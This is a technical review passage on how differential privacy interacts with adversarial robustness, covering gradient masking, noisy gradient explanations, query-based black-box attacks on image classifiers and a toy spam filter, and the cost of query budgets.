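The four networks with z = 1.3 have the same ε, since they differ only in the clipping limit C. Yet Boundary Attack's success rate at distance 1 rose from 21.6% to 86.9% as C went from 1 to 10. An owner who knows ε therefore knows very little about how easily an attacker can fool the model. The rate rose less for the other design, from 38.5% to 57.2%, compared with 27.5% for ordinary training. At distance 2, private training with C = 1 made both designs slightly harder to fool than ordinary training did.

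### Gradient masking

Boundary Attack fooled the networks with C = 10 and z = 2 or 3 on more than 90% of images at distance 1, even though it had far less information than PGD. The same networks had looked fairly robust against PGD, whose success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%.

This is gradient masking, in which the gradient becomes useless to an attacker although small changes to the input can still fool the model. Boenisch and colleagues found more gradients that were exactly zero in the private networks than in ordinary ones. Many of the others were very large. At one layer of the design in the table, gradients ranged from −200 to 200, compared with −10 to 10 after ordinary training.

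The spam filter can show how masking works and why it offers little protection. Suppose its owner multiplies the quantity inside the exponential by 100, so that the score becomes

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−100(4x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.5))).

The boundary between spam and ordinary mail stays where it was, but almost every score is now very close to 0 or 1. The spammer's message at (0.6, 0.5) scores 1.00000 to five decimal places, and so do all four nearby queries with μ = 0.01, so the estimated gradient is zero. If the spammer widens the step to μ = 0.2, the estimate becomes (2.5, −2.5), which points within about 8 degrees of the true direction. Moving the message 0.1 against this estimate, to about (0.53, 0.57), gets it past the filter.

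An evaluator can look for signs of masking in the attack results. Normally, an attack with many steps does better than one with a single step, full access to the model helps more than labels alone, and allowing larger changes raises the success rate. When one of these patterns fails, the attack may be relying on a misleading gradient. Boenisch and colleagues trained three further private networks with settings meant to cause masking. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed changes of 1.34 to 1.82 to succeed every time on these networks, compared with 1.20 on the ordinary network, so they were more robust by that measure. But Boundary Attack succeeded on 81% to 95% of images at distance 1, compared with 19% for the ordinary network.

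A later review, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), misreports this last result. It concludes that privately trained models tend to be less robust, and cites an increase from 19% to 95% in the success of membership inference (detecting whether a record was in the training data). Those figures are Boundary Attack's success rates. The 95% also comes from one of the three networks that the researchers set up to show masking, so it shouldn't be taken as the typical effect of private training.

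### Making private models robust

Bu and Zhang argued that private training doesn't necessarily make models easier to fool. They took an image network pretrained on public ImageNet photographs and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10. They tried many clipping limits and learning rates, which affect how the model learns but not ε. The table shows accuracy under PGD when each pixel could change by up to 4/255, or four brightness levels. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data.

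| Training of the last layer | Settings chosen for accuracy | Settings chosen for robustness | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, ε = 2 | 0.16% | 68.85% | 75.56% |
| Ordinary | 15.99% | 53.56% | 83.07% |

At the same ε, the private model went from failing on nearly every image to resisting the attack on more than two thirds of them, but its accuracy without an attack fell by about three percentage points, from 92.87% to 89.69%. With suitable settings, the private model was also more robust than the ordinary one, but only when neither had adversarial training. When both had it, the ordinary model was more robust by over seven points.

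Bu and Zhang attribute the advantage to clipping. In ordinary training, records that the model fits poorly have larger training gradients and so move the decision boundary more. Clipping makes the records' influence more equal, which in a simple two-class problem can shift the boundary to a place where attacks do less damage. Their argument ignores the noise, and they found that clipping without noise could also match or beat ordinary training. Without noise there is no privacy guarantee, so the robustness they observed doesn't follow from it.

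The result may not carry over to models trained in full. When Bu and Zhang trained all the layers of a network on photographs of faces, its accuracy under an attack of 2/255 was 1.26% with privacy at ε = 2 and 1.19% without. They hadn't searched for the most robust settings for this test, but both figures are close to zero. Their attacks also all used gradients, which gradient masking can defeat. On CIFAR-10, attacks with many steps did slightly better than attacks with one, and larger changes eventually fooled the private model almost every time, which counts against masking. An attack that used only hard labels would have been a more convincing test.

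More recent theory supports the pessimists, although its evidence is limited. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derive an upper limit on a small network's error under attack. The attack adds a part to this limit that grows in proportion to the number of training steps. That part includes a noise term, which grows with the standard deviation of the training noise and with the square root of the number of steps. They argue that the network learns some of the noise as if it were a feature of the data, which an attacker can exploit. A higher limit allows larger errors but doesn't prove that they occur. In their tests on artificial data, however, robustness got worse for some groups as the noise increased.

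Xu and Chen report that, on real images at ε = 3, an attack of 4/255 reduced accuracy from 97% to 95% on MNIST and from 58% to 3% on CIFAR-10. They give no results for an ordinary network for comparison, and ordinary networks also fail badly under attack, so we can't tell from the CIFAR-10 result whether privacy was to blame. In Bu and Zhang's comparison, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 95.25% to zero when the attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

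*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites both sides of this dispute and finds a more direct conflict in another group of privacy defences, which try to stop attackers from reconstructing training data. These defences worked because the models had come to rely on non-robust features, patterns that a tiny change to the input can disrupt. Making such a model harder to fool therefore weakened its privacy.

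Private training can be combined with a separate defence for inputs. *Augment then Smooth* (2023) reports that DP-SGD alone gave unsatisfactory certified robustness, which is a proven guarantee that no input change up to a certain size will alter a prediction. The results improved greatly with noisy copies of the training images and randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of each input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines DP-SGD with input noise at prediction time to obtain a guarantee against an attacker who tampers with both the training data and the input. The training noise limits the influence of a record, and the input noise limits the effect of a small change to an image. Neither is meant to keep the gradient secret, which requires the owner to add noise to the scores and explanations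 that the service returns.

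## How is the noise on a released gradient set, and what can an attacker still learn?

DAIS ITA published no mechanism, but one of its two references describes DP-SGD, whose clipping and Gaussian noise also work for the input gradient. The mechanism below is a reconstruction from standard parts, and the researchers may have intended a different design.

### Clip, then add noise

The owner chooses a maximum length C and a noise level σ in advance. For each query, the service then does three things:

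1. It computes the input gradient g.
2. It shortens g if necessary, so that ḡ = g · min(1, C/‖g‖).
3. It returns y = ḡ + Z, where Z is a list of n independent normal numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Clipping keeps the gradient's direction and limits the sensitivity, which could otherwise be very large. The ordinary spam filter's gradient is never longer than 1.25, but the steeper version, with the factor of 100, has gradients up to 125 long. The owner has to choose C without looking at the gradient being clipped, because if C depended on each gradient's length, the size of the noise would reveal that length.

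Under local differential privacy, the sensitivity is the largest possible distance between two clipped gradients. This occurs when both have length C and point in opposite directions, so Δ = 2C.

With C = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard formula gives σ = 2 · √(2 ln 125,000) ≈ 9.69. Clipping reduces the spam filter's gradient from (0.961, −0.721) to (0.80, −0.60), and a typical release after adding noise might be (−7.1, 12.4).

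For an ImageNet photograph, with n = 150,528, the noise has a length of about 9.69 · √150,528 ≈ 3,760, while the gradient's length is at most 1. At that maximum length, the average cosine between the release and the true gradient is about 1/3,760, or 0.0003. The cosine of a single release typically varies by about 0.0026 by chance, so the release points within 90 degrees of the true gradient only 54% of the time. Shorter gradients are even harder to detect.

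The standard formula is a little wasteful, and its theorem only covers values of ε below 1. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, derived the exact condition for Gaussian noise to be (ε, δ)-differentially private:

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is at most t. For ε = 1, this gives σ ≈ 7.46. The larger value of 9.69 achieves an ε of about 0.75. The average cosine is about 0.0003 either way.

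### Telling two gradients apart

Suppose an attacker has narrowed the possibilities down to two gradients, g₁ and g₂, and wants to know which one is behind the release. Differential privacy is equivalent to a limit on the errors in this kind of test, as *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) explains. For Gaussian noise, everything depends on the separation d = ‖g₁ − g₂‖/σ. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, show that a test with a false-positive rate of α has a true-positive rate of at most

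Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + d).

With σ = 9.69, two opposite gradients of length 1 have a separation of 2/9.69 ≈ 0.21. An attacker with a 5% false positive rate then has a true positive rate of at most 7.5%. If both gradients are equally likely to begin with, the attacker's best guess is right 54% of the time. Dong and colleagues consider a separation of up to 0.5 reasonably private and say that a separation of 6 or more provides almost no privacy guarantee.

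This result doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. The spammer with two features and the attacker with 150,528 do equally well, provided both know the two candidates.

*A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that Gaussian noise doesn't satisfy a pure guarantee, one with δ = 0, for any finite ε. An output far enough out in the direction of g₁ can favour g₁ over g₂ by any factor. With σ = 9.69, this factor exceeds e in about one release in a million.

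### Estimating the whole gradient

Most attackers want to estimate all n entries rather than choose between two candidates, and Fisher information limits how well they can do this. Fisher information measures how sharply the distribution of the release changes when the secret changes slightly. *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information* (Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten, 2021) proposes it as a measure of how much a trained model reveals about its data.

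The Fisher information of the noisy gradient is 1/σ² per entry. By the Cramér–Rao bound, any unbiased estimate of the true gradient (one that is right on average) has an expected total squared error of at least nσ². At σ = 9.69 this is about 14 million, while the true gradient's squared length is 1. The released gradient already has exactly this expected error, so no unbiased estimate computed from it can be more accurate.

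Real attackers use prior knowledge, which makes their estimates biased. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, give a bound that also covers these attackers. Suppose the attacker knows only that the gradient has a length of about 1 and could point anywhere. The bound on the average total squared error is then

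nσ² / (1 + nσ²).

At σ = 9.69 this is 1 to six decimal places, practically the same error as ignoring the release and guessing zero. Balle and Wang describe the estimator that reaches the bound. It multiplies the whole release by a constant less than 1, which reduces the error but leaves the direction unchanged, so it doesn't help an attacker who only needs to know which direction to step.

### Would another kind of noise do better?

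Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation*, worked out the best that any mechanism can do under pure local differential privacy. Their result concerns the average of N vectors that belong to different people, each of length at most C. For ε up to 1, the smallest achievable worst-case squared error is, up to a constant factor,

C² · min(1, n/(Nε²)).

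With N = 1 and n = 150,528, the minimum is C², so a single answer leaves an error about as large as the vector itself. The same reasoning applies to a single fixed gradient. An answer with a small ε carries at most about ε² of information, while identifying one direction in n dimensions takes an amount proportional to n.

They also give a mechanism that achieves this rate. For a gradient of length C, it tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 73% at ε = 1. It then returns a random vector of fixed length, drawn from the half of space on the gradient's side if the coin lands heads and from the opposite half if it lands tails. At ImageNet size with ε = 1, the returned vector must have a length of about 1,050C for its average to equal the gradient, and its average cosine with the gradient is about 0.00095.

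This is three and a half times the cosine that Gaussian noise gives at the nominal ε of 1, and the answer is on the correct side 73% of the time, compared with 54% under Gaussian noise. Laplace noise, the common alternative, does much worse because its squared error grows with n² rather than n. The choice of noise therefore matters, but even the optimal mechanism returns a vector that is almost entirely random. *Fisher information under local differential privacy* (2020) derives lower bounds of the best possible order for other estimation problems at every ε above 0, so the evidence that privacy reduces accuracy in high dimensions doesn't depend on one method of proof.

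### How much noise is enough to remove the advantage?

The owner could instead begin with what the attacker can already do. An attacker with scores alone has an estimate whose squared error is (n + 1)‖g‖²/B after B query pairs. The noisy explanation has a squared error of nσ². For a gradient of length 1, the two are almost equal when

σ = 1/√B.

One noisy explanation is therefore about as accurate as an estimate from 1/σ² pairs of score queries. For an attacker who can already make 1,000 pairs, which give a cosine of about 0.08, an explanation with σ = 0.0316 is no more accurate. This σ is about 300 times smaller than the value the formula gives for ε = 1.

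The table shows four noise levels for C = 1, n = 150,528 and δ = 0.00001. The last column is the attacker's accuracy in telling a gradient from its opposite.

| σ | Worth in score-query pairs | Average cosine | ε by the standard formula | Exact ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.69 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 1 | 0.75 | 54% |
| 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.0018 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.026 | 97 | 284 | Almost 100% |
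| 0.0316 | 1,000 | 0.08 | 306 | 2,270 | Almost 100% |

At low noise levels, the standard formula gives a value of ε that is far too small, which makes the release look more private than it is. In the formula, ε is inversely proportional to σ, but Balle and Wang prove that for large ε it must be at least Δ²/(2σ²), which is 2,000 at σ = 0.0316. They also show that when an attacker compares two opposite gradients, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true one is normally distributed, here with mean 2,000 and standard deviation 63. Practically every release therefore exceeds the formula's limit of 306.

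Noise of σ = 0.0316 removes the attacker's advantage in accuracy but not in number of queries. The explanation is no more accurate than an estimate from 1,000 score pairs, but it takes one query instead of 2,000. An attacker who has both can average the two estimates, which raises the cosine from 0.08 to 0.11. With σ = 0.1, the explanation adds only the equivalent of 100 pairs to the 1,000, and the cosine rises to about 0.085.

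A stricter owner would want a query that returns an explanation to be worth no more than any other query, which is half a pair. This takes σ = 1.41 and gives an exact ε of 6.6 for a single release; repeated releases increase it. In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) use a rule of thumb in which an ε of up to 1 is strong, up to 10 is reasonable and anything higher is weak. They note that the upper two tiers are supported by common practice and tests of attacks rather than a theorem. An ε of 6.6 is reasonable by this rule, so the formal guarantee may still mean something when the owner removes the explanation's per-query advantage, although an explanation with a cosine of 0.0018 is of little use to honest users either.

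### Why a guarantee can be empty while the gradient stays hard to find

At σ = 0.0316 and ε ≈ 2,270, an attacker who knows a gradient except for its sign can determine the sign with near certainty, but an attacker without that knowledge can recover hardly any of the gradient.

In a gradient of length 1 with 150,528 entries, a typical entry is about 0.0026, which is 12 times smaller than the noise. An attacker who looks at one pixel will guess its sign correctly about 53% of the time. But an attacker who has a candidate gradient knows which sign to expect at every pixel and can combine the weak evidence from all of them. The combined evidence separates the candidate from its opposite by 63 standard deviations. Without a candidate, the attacker doesn't know how to combine the pixels.

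Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues at Apple (2018) base a weaker guarantee on this distinction in *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning*. They accept that the usual guarantee is "almost vacuous" when ε is much larger than 1, and consider an attacker who knows very little in advance. Suppose that without the release, any guess has a probability of at most p of being close enough to the secret. Under pure differential privacy, the release can multiply the odds between any two possibilities by at most e^ε, so the probability after the release is at most e^ε · p.

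In high dimensions, p can be so small that this is a strong guarantee even at a large ε. When the gradient could point in any direction in n dimensions, Bhowmick and colleagues show that the probability of an estimate with a cosine of at least cos θ is at most about

exp(ε − n cos²θ/2),

for a small cosine. At ImageNet size and a cosine of 0.08, their more precise version is negligible until ε is close to 500. A pure guarantee with ε = 300 would therefore stop this attacker from even matching 1,000 score pairs, although it would do nothing to hide which of two known gradients is the true one.

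This makes the error in the standard formula dangerous. An owner who set σ = 0.0316, got ε = 306 from that formula and put it into this bound would conclude that an attacker could almost never reach a cosine of 0.08. Allowing for δ would raise the probability to about one in 100,000. But the average release already has that cosine. The exact ε is 2,270, well above 500, so the bound gives no guarantee.

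Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022) make a similar argument for training data in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, using a value such as a person's age on a scale from 0 to 100. At ε = 2, an attacker might be able to tell with 88% accuracy whether someone's record was in the data, but an unbiased estimate of that person's age would still have a typical error of about 20 years. Bourne and Allison prove that, for models trained on photographs of celebrities at ε = 16, an attacker's average error in reconstructing a training photograph is at least 51% of the error from the best guess without the model.

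Such results are less reassuring when the secret is a gradient. By Bourne and Allison's measure, the release with σ = 0.0316 leaves the attacker with 99.7% of the error from guessing zero, but the attacker's estimate still has a cosine of 0.08 with the true gradient. Recognising a face requires most of the picture, whereas an attacker can make progress towards an adversarial example with a direction only slightly aligned with the gradient. An owner should therefore judge this defence by the cosine rather than the reconstruction error.

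### What if the attacker already knows something?

The weaker guarantee also depends on the attacker knowing little beforehand. Bhowmick and colleagues intended it for "curious onlookers", such as a company's own employees, and recommend a small ε against powerful outsiders. Their bound includes a term for prior knowledge, which adds to ε in the exponent. If an attacker has a surrogate model whose gradient is known to have a cosine of at least 0.2 with the target's, this term is at least 3,000 for ImageNet-sized inputs. The bound is then useless, but this attacker already has a better direction than 1,000 score pairs would provide.

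The release can help such an attacker choose between surrogates. To test a surrogate, the attacker takes the dot product of its gradient and the release. If the surrogate's gradient and the true gradient before noise both have length 1, the result is their cosine plus noise with standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.0316, the attacker can use one release to estimate the cosine for every surrogate they own to within a few hundredths. With five surrogates, this is enough to find nearly the best mixture. At σ = 9.69, the noise would be far larger than any possible cosine.

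Knowing that the gradient is sparse, with only a few entries that matter, can help an attacker even more. Suppose ten of the 150,528 entries have a value of 0.316 and the rest are zero. When σ = 0.0316, the largest noise value is usually about 0.15, so the ten nonzero entries stand out. An attacker who keeps only the entries above 0.16 gets an estimate with a cosine of about 0.995. At σ = 9.69, the noise would hide even a gradient concentrated on a single pixel. Networks trained on adversarial examples have sparser gradient maps than ordinary ones, so the owner of a robust model may need more noise.

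Both kinds of knowledge would also help an attacker who has exact scores. The attacker can measure how well each surrogate's gradient fits the target with one pair of score queries per surrogate, and can use sparsity to learn much more from 1,000 random pairs. An owner who still returns exact scores therefore gains little from a small ε on the explanation, and it makes more sense to compare the explanation's value with that of the scores. A small ε is worth the added noise only if the owner also protects the scores, because it then limits what any attacker can learn from the service's answers, whatever they already know.

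### Do weaker neighbours or fewer dimensions close the gap?

Metric privacy gives up the requirement that all gradients be equally hard to tell apart. It lets the limit grow with the distance between them:

Pr[M(g₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(κ‖g₁ − g₂‖) · Pr[M(g₂) ∈ S],

where κ is the privacy loss per unit of distance. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) defines a Gaussian version, in which the test between two secrets becomes easier as the distance between them grows. The noisy gradient fits this version without any change, since its separation is ‖g₁ − g₂‖/σ.

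An owner with σ = 0.0316 can therefore truthfully claim ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for any two gradients that are at most 0.0085 apart. This guarantee hides the gradient's sign at any one typical pixel, because reversing that sign moves the gradient by 0.0052. But two gradients of length 1 that are 0.0085 apart differ in direction by only half a degree, so an attacker who follows the wrong one loses less than 0.01% of the effect on the score.

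To hide whether a direction is any use at all, the guarantee has to cover perpendicular gradients, which are √2 apart. At ε = 1, that reduces the necessary noise only from 7.46 to 5.28. Metric privacy therefore offers a small ε with little noise only for differences that don't matter to the attacker. Maeng and colleagues criticise a related use of metric privacy because its radius is hard to interpret. For gradients, the radius at least has a natural interpretation, because the distance between two directions determines how much an attacker loses by confusing them.

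Reducing the number of dimensions has a larger effect. The owner could divide the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid and return 49 numbers, each describing how fast the score rises when all the pixels in one region brighten together. With σ = 9.69, the noise has a length of about 68, and the released vector has an average cosine of 0.015 with the true regional gradient. That is 55 times higher than at full resolution, but the noise moves the cosine up or down by about 0.14, so the release is still on the correct side only 54% of the time.

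With 49 regions, a moderately accurate explanation, with a cosine of 0.5, requires σ = 0.25, which gives an exact ε of about 66. At full resolution, the same cosine requires an ε of about 102,000. Other mechanisms could do better than Gaussian noise, but the bound from Bhowmick and colleagues also limits them. If the gradient could point in any direction, a mechanism with a pure differential privacy guarantee needs an ε of at least about 8 for 49 regions, and about 21,700 for all the pixels, to reach a cosine of 0.5 at least half the time.

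The attacker also has less to gain from a regional explanation, because they can estimate the values for 49 regions themselves with only 98 score queries, using two-sided finite differences. Like a Grad-CAM map, these values lack pixel-level detail.

Reducing the dimensions further cannot make an explanation accurate at ε = 1. Suppose the explanation were a single bit indicating whether the score rises or falls as one feature increases. Duchi and colleagues show that, under a pure guarantee with ε = 1, any test between two equally likely possibilities must be wrong at least 27% of the time. That limit applies to the honest user as well as the attacker.

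## What happens to the guarantee as the attacker asks more questions?

The figures given so far for noisy gradients apply to a single release. If the service draws new noise for every answer, an attacker can average k answers for the same photograph, just as the spammer could average noisy scores. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise from σ to σ/√k.

The guarantee weakens at the same rate, because averaging k answers multiplies the separation d between two candidate gradients (their distance divided by σ) by √k. Dong and colleagues prove the general rule for Gaussian noise: releases with separations d₁, …, d_k reveal as much together as one release with separation

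√(d₁² + … + d_k²).

An attacker who averages repeated answers reaches this limit, so no better analysis could prove a smaller loss for the owner. The table shows what happens to the release with σ = 9.69, C = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The last column gives the attacker's accuracy in telling a gradient of length 1 from its opposite.

| Releases | Noise in the average | Exact ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
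| 1 | 9.69 | 0.75 | 54% |
| 10 | 3.06 | 2.7 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.97 | 10.4 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 48 | 99.9% |

To keep ε at 0.75 over 1,000 releases, the owner has to multiply the noise by √1,000, or about 32, which makes σ about 306. Under the simplest composition rule, which adds up the values of ε and δ, the owner would have to multiply the original noise by about 1,260. Dong and colleagues also show that no single pair of ε and δ describes a composition exactly, so the owner should combine the separations first and convert to ε and δ at the end.

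The rule still applies when the attacker submits a different photograph each time, using earlier answers to choose the next one. *Gaussian Differential Private Bootstrap by Subsampling* (2025) states the rule for releases that depend on earlier outputs, as long as each release meets its own limit whatever the earlier outputs were.

As with a single release, the guarantee can be lost while the gradient remains hard to estimate. The average of 1,000 releases of an ImageNet gradient has a cosine of only about 0.008 with the true gradient. Matching the cosine of 0.08 that 2,000 exact score queries provide would take about 94,000 releases. But the attacker doesn't have to collect them all at one input. The gradient changes slowly over many small steps, so the errors in successive releases partly cancel.

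### Noise on the scores

An attacker who estimates the gradient from noisy scores can average too, and can also choose the step size μ. Suppose the service adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every score. In the random-direction estimator, each pair of queries then contributes an extra error of

(z − z′) · u / (2μB),

where z and z′ are the two noise values. The difference z − z′ has variance 2σ², and the squared length of u is n on average. The total variance that one pair adds is therefore 2σ²n/(4μ²B²), and B independent pairs add

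nσ² / (2μ²B).

The estimator's random directions already give it a variance of (n + 1)‖g‖²/B, and the noise multiplies this by about 1 + σ²/(2μ²‖g‖²). For a given gradient, the increase depends on the ratio σ/μ. With an ImageNet gradient of length 1, σ = 0.01 and 1,000 pairs, a step of μ = 0.001 multiplies the variance by 51 and lowers the cosine from 0.08 to 0.011. A step of μ = 0.01 multiplies the variance by only 1.5 and gives a cosine of 0.066.

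The attacker can't keep widening the step, because a wider step makes the estimate describe a wider neighbourhood of the input. On average, the estimate equals the gradient of a blurred score, which is the score averaged over normal noise of standard deviation μ around x. The effect of curvature is easy to calculate for the spam filter. The table shows the error in the first entry of its gradient, whose true value is 0.961, for two-sided finite differences with σ = 0.01.

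| Step size μ | Error from noise | Error from curvature | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.0001 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.003 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.011 | 0.072 |
| 0.15 | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.053 |
| 0.2 | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.056 |
| 0.3 | 0.024 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best step is around 0.15, and even at 0.3 the curvature turns the estimated direction by only about one degree. Widening the step does more harm to attacks on neural networks. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), increasing it from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rates of two attacks on ImageNet from about 5% to 23% and 26%.

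### Is it worth repeating a query?

Security researchers often test a randomised defence with an attack called expectation over transformation, which sends each query M times and averages the answers. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, point out that this divides the variance only by M. The standard deviation is then σ/√M, however, which approaches zero as M grows. They also find an error that averaging doesn't remove, because their attacker averages the logarithms of the noisy scores, which isn't the same as taking the logarithm of the average. An attacker who averages the scores before taking the logarithm can make this error as small as they like.

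Qin and colleagues add the noise to the input instead, so the service answers for a slightly altered image. They prove an upper bound on how far an attack that averages M answers can remain from a point where the gradient is zero. One term of this bound doesn't shrink as M grows, and they conclude that averaging has limited value. However, an upper bound on the attacker's error doesn't show that the error is large. With enough repeats, the attacker learns the exact values of the score averaged over the service's noise. This averaged score is at least as smooth as the original, so the theory of attacks without noise applies to it. The term that doesn't shrink therefore seems to come from the method of proof.

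There is a better reason to doubt the value of repeats. Suppose the attacker has Q queries in total and sends each one M times, which leaves Q/(2M) random directions. The variance of the estimate is then

2M(n + 1)‖g‖²/Q + nσ²/(μ²Q).

M doesn't appear in the noise term, so repeating queries reduces that term no more than trying new directions would, and it makes the other term larger. The random-direction estimator therefore does best with M = 1. This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that, with a fixed number of queries, two attacks of this type on ImageNet failed slightly more often when they repeated queries. Repeats did help several attacks that search without estimating a gradient.

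*CREDIT* (2026), a paper on defending models against copying, similarly argues that repeating queries under a fixed budget leaves fewer distinct ones to learn from, and concludes that averaging is impractical for the attacker. That conclusion is less reassuring for gradient estimation, because the attacker can average the noise across different queries without repeating any.

### What do the proved lower bounds cover?

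An estimator's variance describes one method of attack, and a better method might need fewer queries. Mathematicians who study optimisation have proved limits that apply to every method of minimising an unknown function using only noisy values at chosen points.

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, assume that the function is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with at least a certain curvature everywhere) and that its gradient doesn't change too abruptly. Each answer has independent noise with variance σ². For n of at least 8 and a sufficiently large number of queries T, the expected gap between the value that any method finds and the true minimum is, for the hardest function in this class, at least

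c · √(nσ²/T),

where c doesn't depend on n, σ or T. If the owner doubles the noise, the attacker needs four times as many queries to bring this limit back to where it was. With noisy gradients instead of noisy values, the gap can shrink in proportion to 1/T, which is much faster. They also give a method that only learns which of two points probably has the lower value. Its error shrinks at the same rate in T, though it grows faster with n. Hiding the scores and returning only comparisons therefore doesn't change how the error falls with the number of queries.

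*On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Shamir, 2012) shows that the best achievable error for this class is proportional to √(n²/T), so the number of queries has to grow with the square of the dimension. For quadratic functions, however, Shamir gives a method whose error is proportional to n²/T. The method works because a quadratic function lets the attacker query far from the point of interest, where the differences in value are large compared with the noise. Jamieson and colleagues' proof also uses quadratic functions, but it rules out distant queries by confining the search to a region that shrinks as T grows. Both results fit the spam-filter example, in which a wide step overcomes the noise but curvature limits how wide the step can be.

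The attacker also needs fewer rounds if two answers contain the same noise. In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013), each query returns the value of a randomly drawn version of a convex function of n variables. If the attacker can query only one point of each version, the worst-case error after k rounds is at least proportional to n/√k. If the attacker can query two points of the same version, the error falls to √(n/k), because the shared noise largely cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. Single values therefore require about n times as many rounds for the same accuracy.

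These bounds describe the hardest function in a class, so they don't give an owner a guarantee for a particular neural network. The network's score isn't convex in its input. A larger class that includes non-convex functions as well as the convex ones has a worst case at least as hard, but the owner's network may be much easier. The attacker also doesn't need to find the minimum, only a nearby point on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Jamieson and colleagues' bound requires T to be large, and they don't say how large in practice, whereas an attack may need only a few hundred queries. The theory supports the claim that noise can slow an attacker down, but even in the worst case the attacker's error tends to zero as the queries accumulate.

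### What a query budget costs

The most direct defence against averaging is to stop answering after a fixed number of queries, so that the owner can work out in advance how much noise the whole series needs. The spam filter's score lies between 0 and 1, so its sensitivity is 1, and σ = 4.84 gives a single answer the same ε of 0.75 as before. With that much noise, even a spam message that scores 1 before noise is added would be labelled correctly only 54% of the time. To keep the same ε across 1,000 queries, σ has to be about 153, and the label is right 50.1% of the time.

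Experiments on private prediction show how answering more queries reduces accuracy under a fixed privacy guarantee. Private prediction adds noise to a model's answers to protect its training data rather than its gradient, but the same composition rules apply. In *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*, Van der Maaten and Hannun (2020) compared it with private training, after which a model can answer any number of queries with no further privacy loss. Their best prediction method trained 256 models on separate parts of the MNIST digits and took a randomised vote for each answer. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, this beat private training for up to about 80 predictions. With δ = 0.00001, private training was at least as accurate at every budget. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network and a vote among 16 models, private training overtook the vote after about five predictions.

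Van der Maaten and Hannun suspected that their accounting overstated the privacy loss. It assumed that the loss grows in proportion to the number of predictions when δ = 0, and with the square root of that number otherwise. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, tested a similar voting method under favourable conditions. They used the exact composition rule for Gaussian noise and chose the best number of models without counting that choice towards the privacy loss. They required the total guarantee after all the queries to match ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. On all six data sets, which covered tables, images and text, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing as the number of queries grew.

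Zhu and colleagues avoid the collapse by using a different guarantee, PAC privacy. It assumes that the owner draws the training set at random from a known collection, here 128 subsets, and limits how much the answers improve an attacker's guess about which subset was drawn. The amount of noise depends on how much the outputs of models trained on these subsets differ, not on the worst case. If nearly all the models classify a photograph as a cat, the answer needs hardly any noise.

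On CIFAR-10, this method was 87.79% accurate, compared with 97.37% for an ordinary model. After a million queries, an attacker could tell whether a given record was in the training data at most 51.08% of the time. The budget is still finite, but it would take about 477 million queries for protection against this attack to fall to the level that ε = 1 gives.

This wouldn't protect the gradient. The noise is smallest where the models agree, so the service reveals the class boundary they share, which is what someone looking for adversarial examples needs. To hide the gradient in the same way, the owner would need many models that classify equally well but have very different gradients.

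A budget also has to cover everyone who might cooperate. Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, consider privacy for a single prediction suitable when each user asks few queries and users don't share the answers. An attacker with ten accounts, each with a budget of 100 queries, breaks this assumption by combining 1,000 answers, and the privacy loss is that of 1,000 releases. To guarantee privacy against such an attacker, the owner has to set one budget for all users together. A busy service would soon use it up, and an attacker could exhaust it on purpose. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to differential privacy, cites Van der Maaten and Hannun's results and notes that private training is often the better choice when the service needs a large budget.

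### Fixing the noise

The owner could instead make sure the attacker learns nothing from repeating a query. *ADS-C* (2026), a defence against model copying, distorts each answer by an amount that depends only on the input, so the same query always gets the same reply. An owner who uses random noise can do the same by deriving the noise from the input and a secret key. But then, if the noise changes the label of an honest user's photograph, asking again won't correct it.

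Reusing the same noise for a repeated input stops an attacker from averaging the noise away with exact repeats, but the random-direction estimator never sends the same input twice. Even a change too small to see gets new noise, so the variance formula for noisy scores stays the same. The formal guarantee still weakens with every distinct input.

Giving nearby inputs the same noise would prevent this kind of averaging, but it would make the attack even easier. The attacker subtracts the scores of two nearby inputs, so any noise they share cancels at once, without the averaging over many directions needed to remove noise that differs between them.

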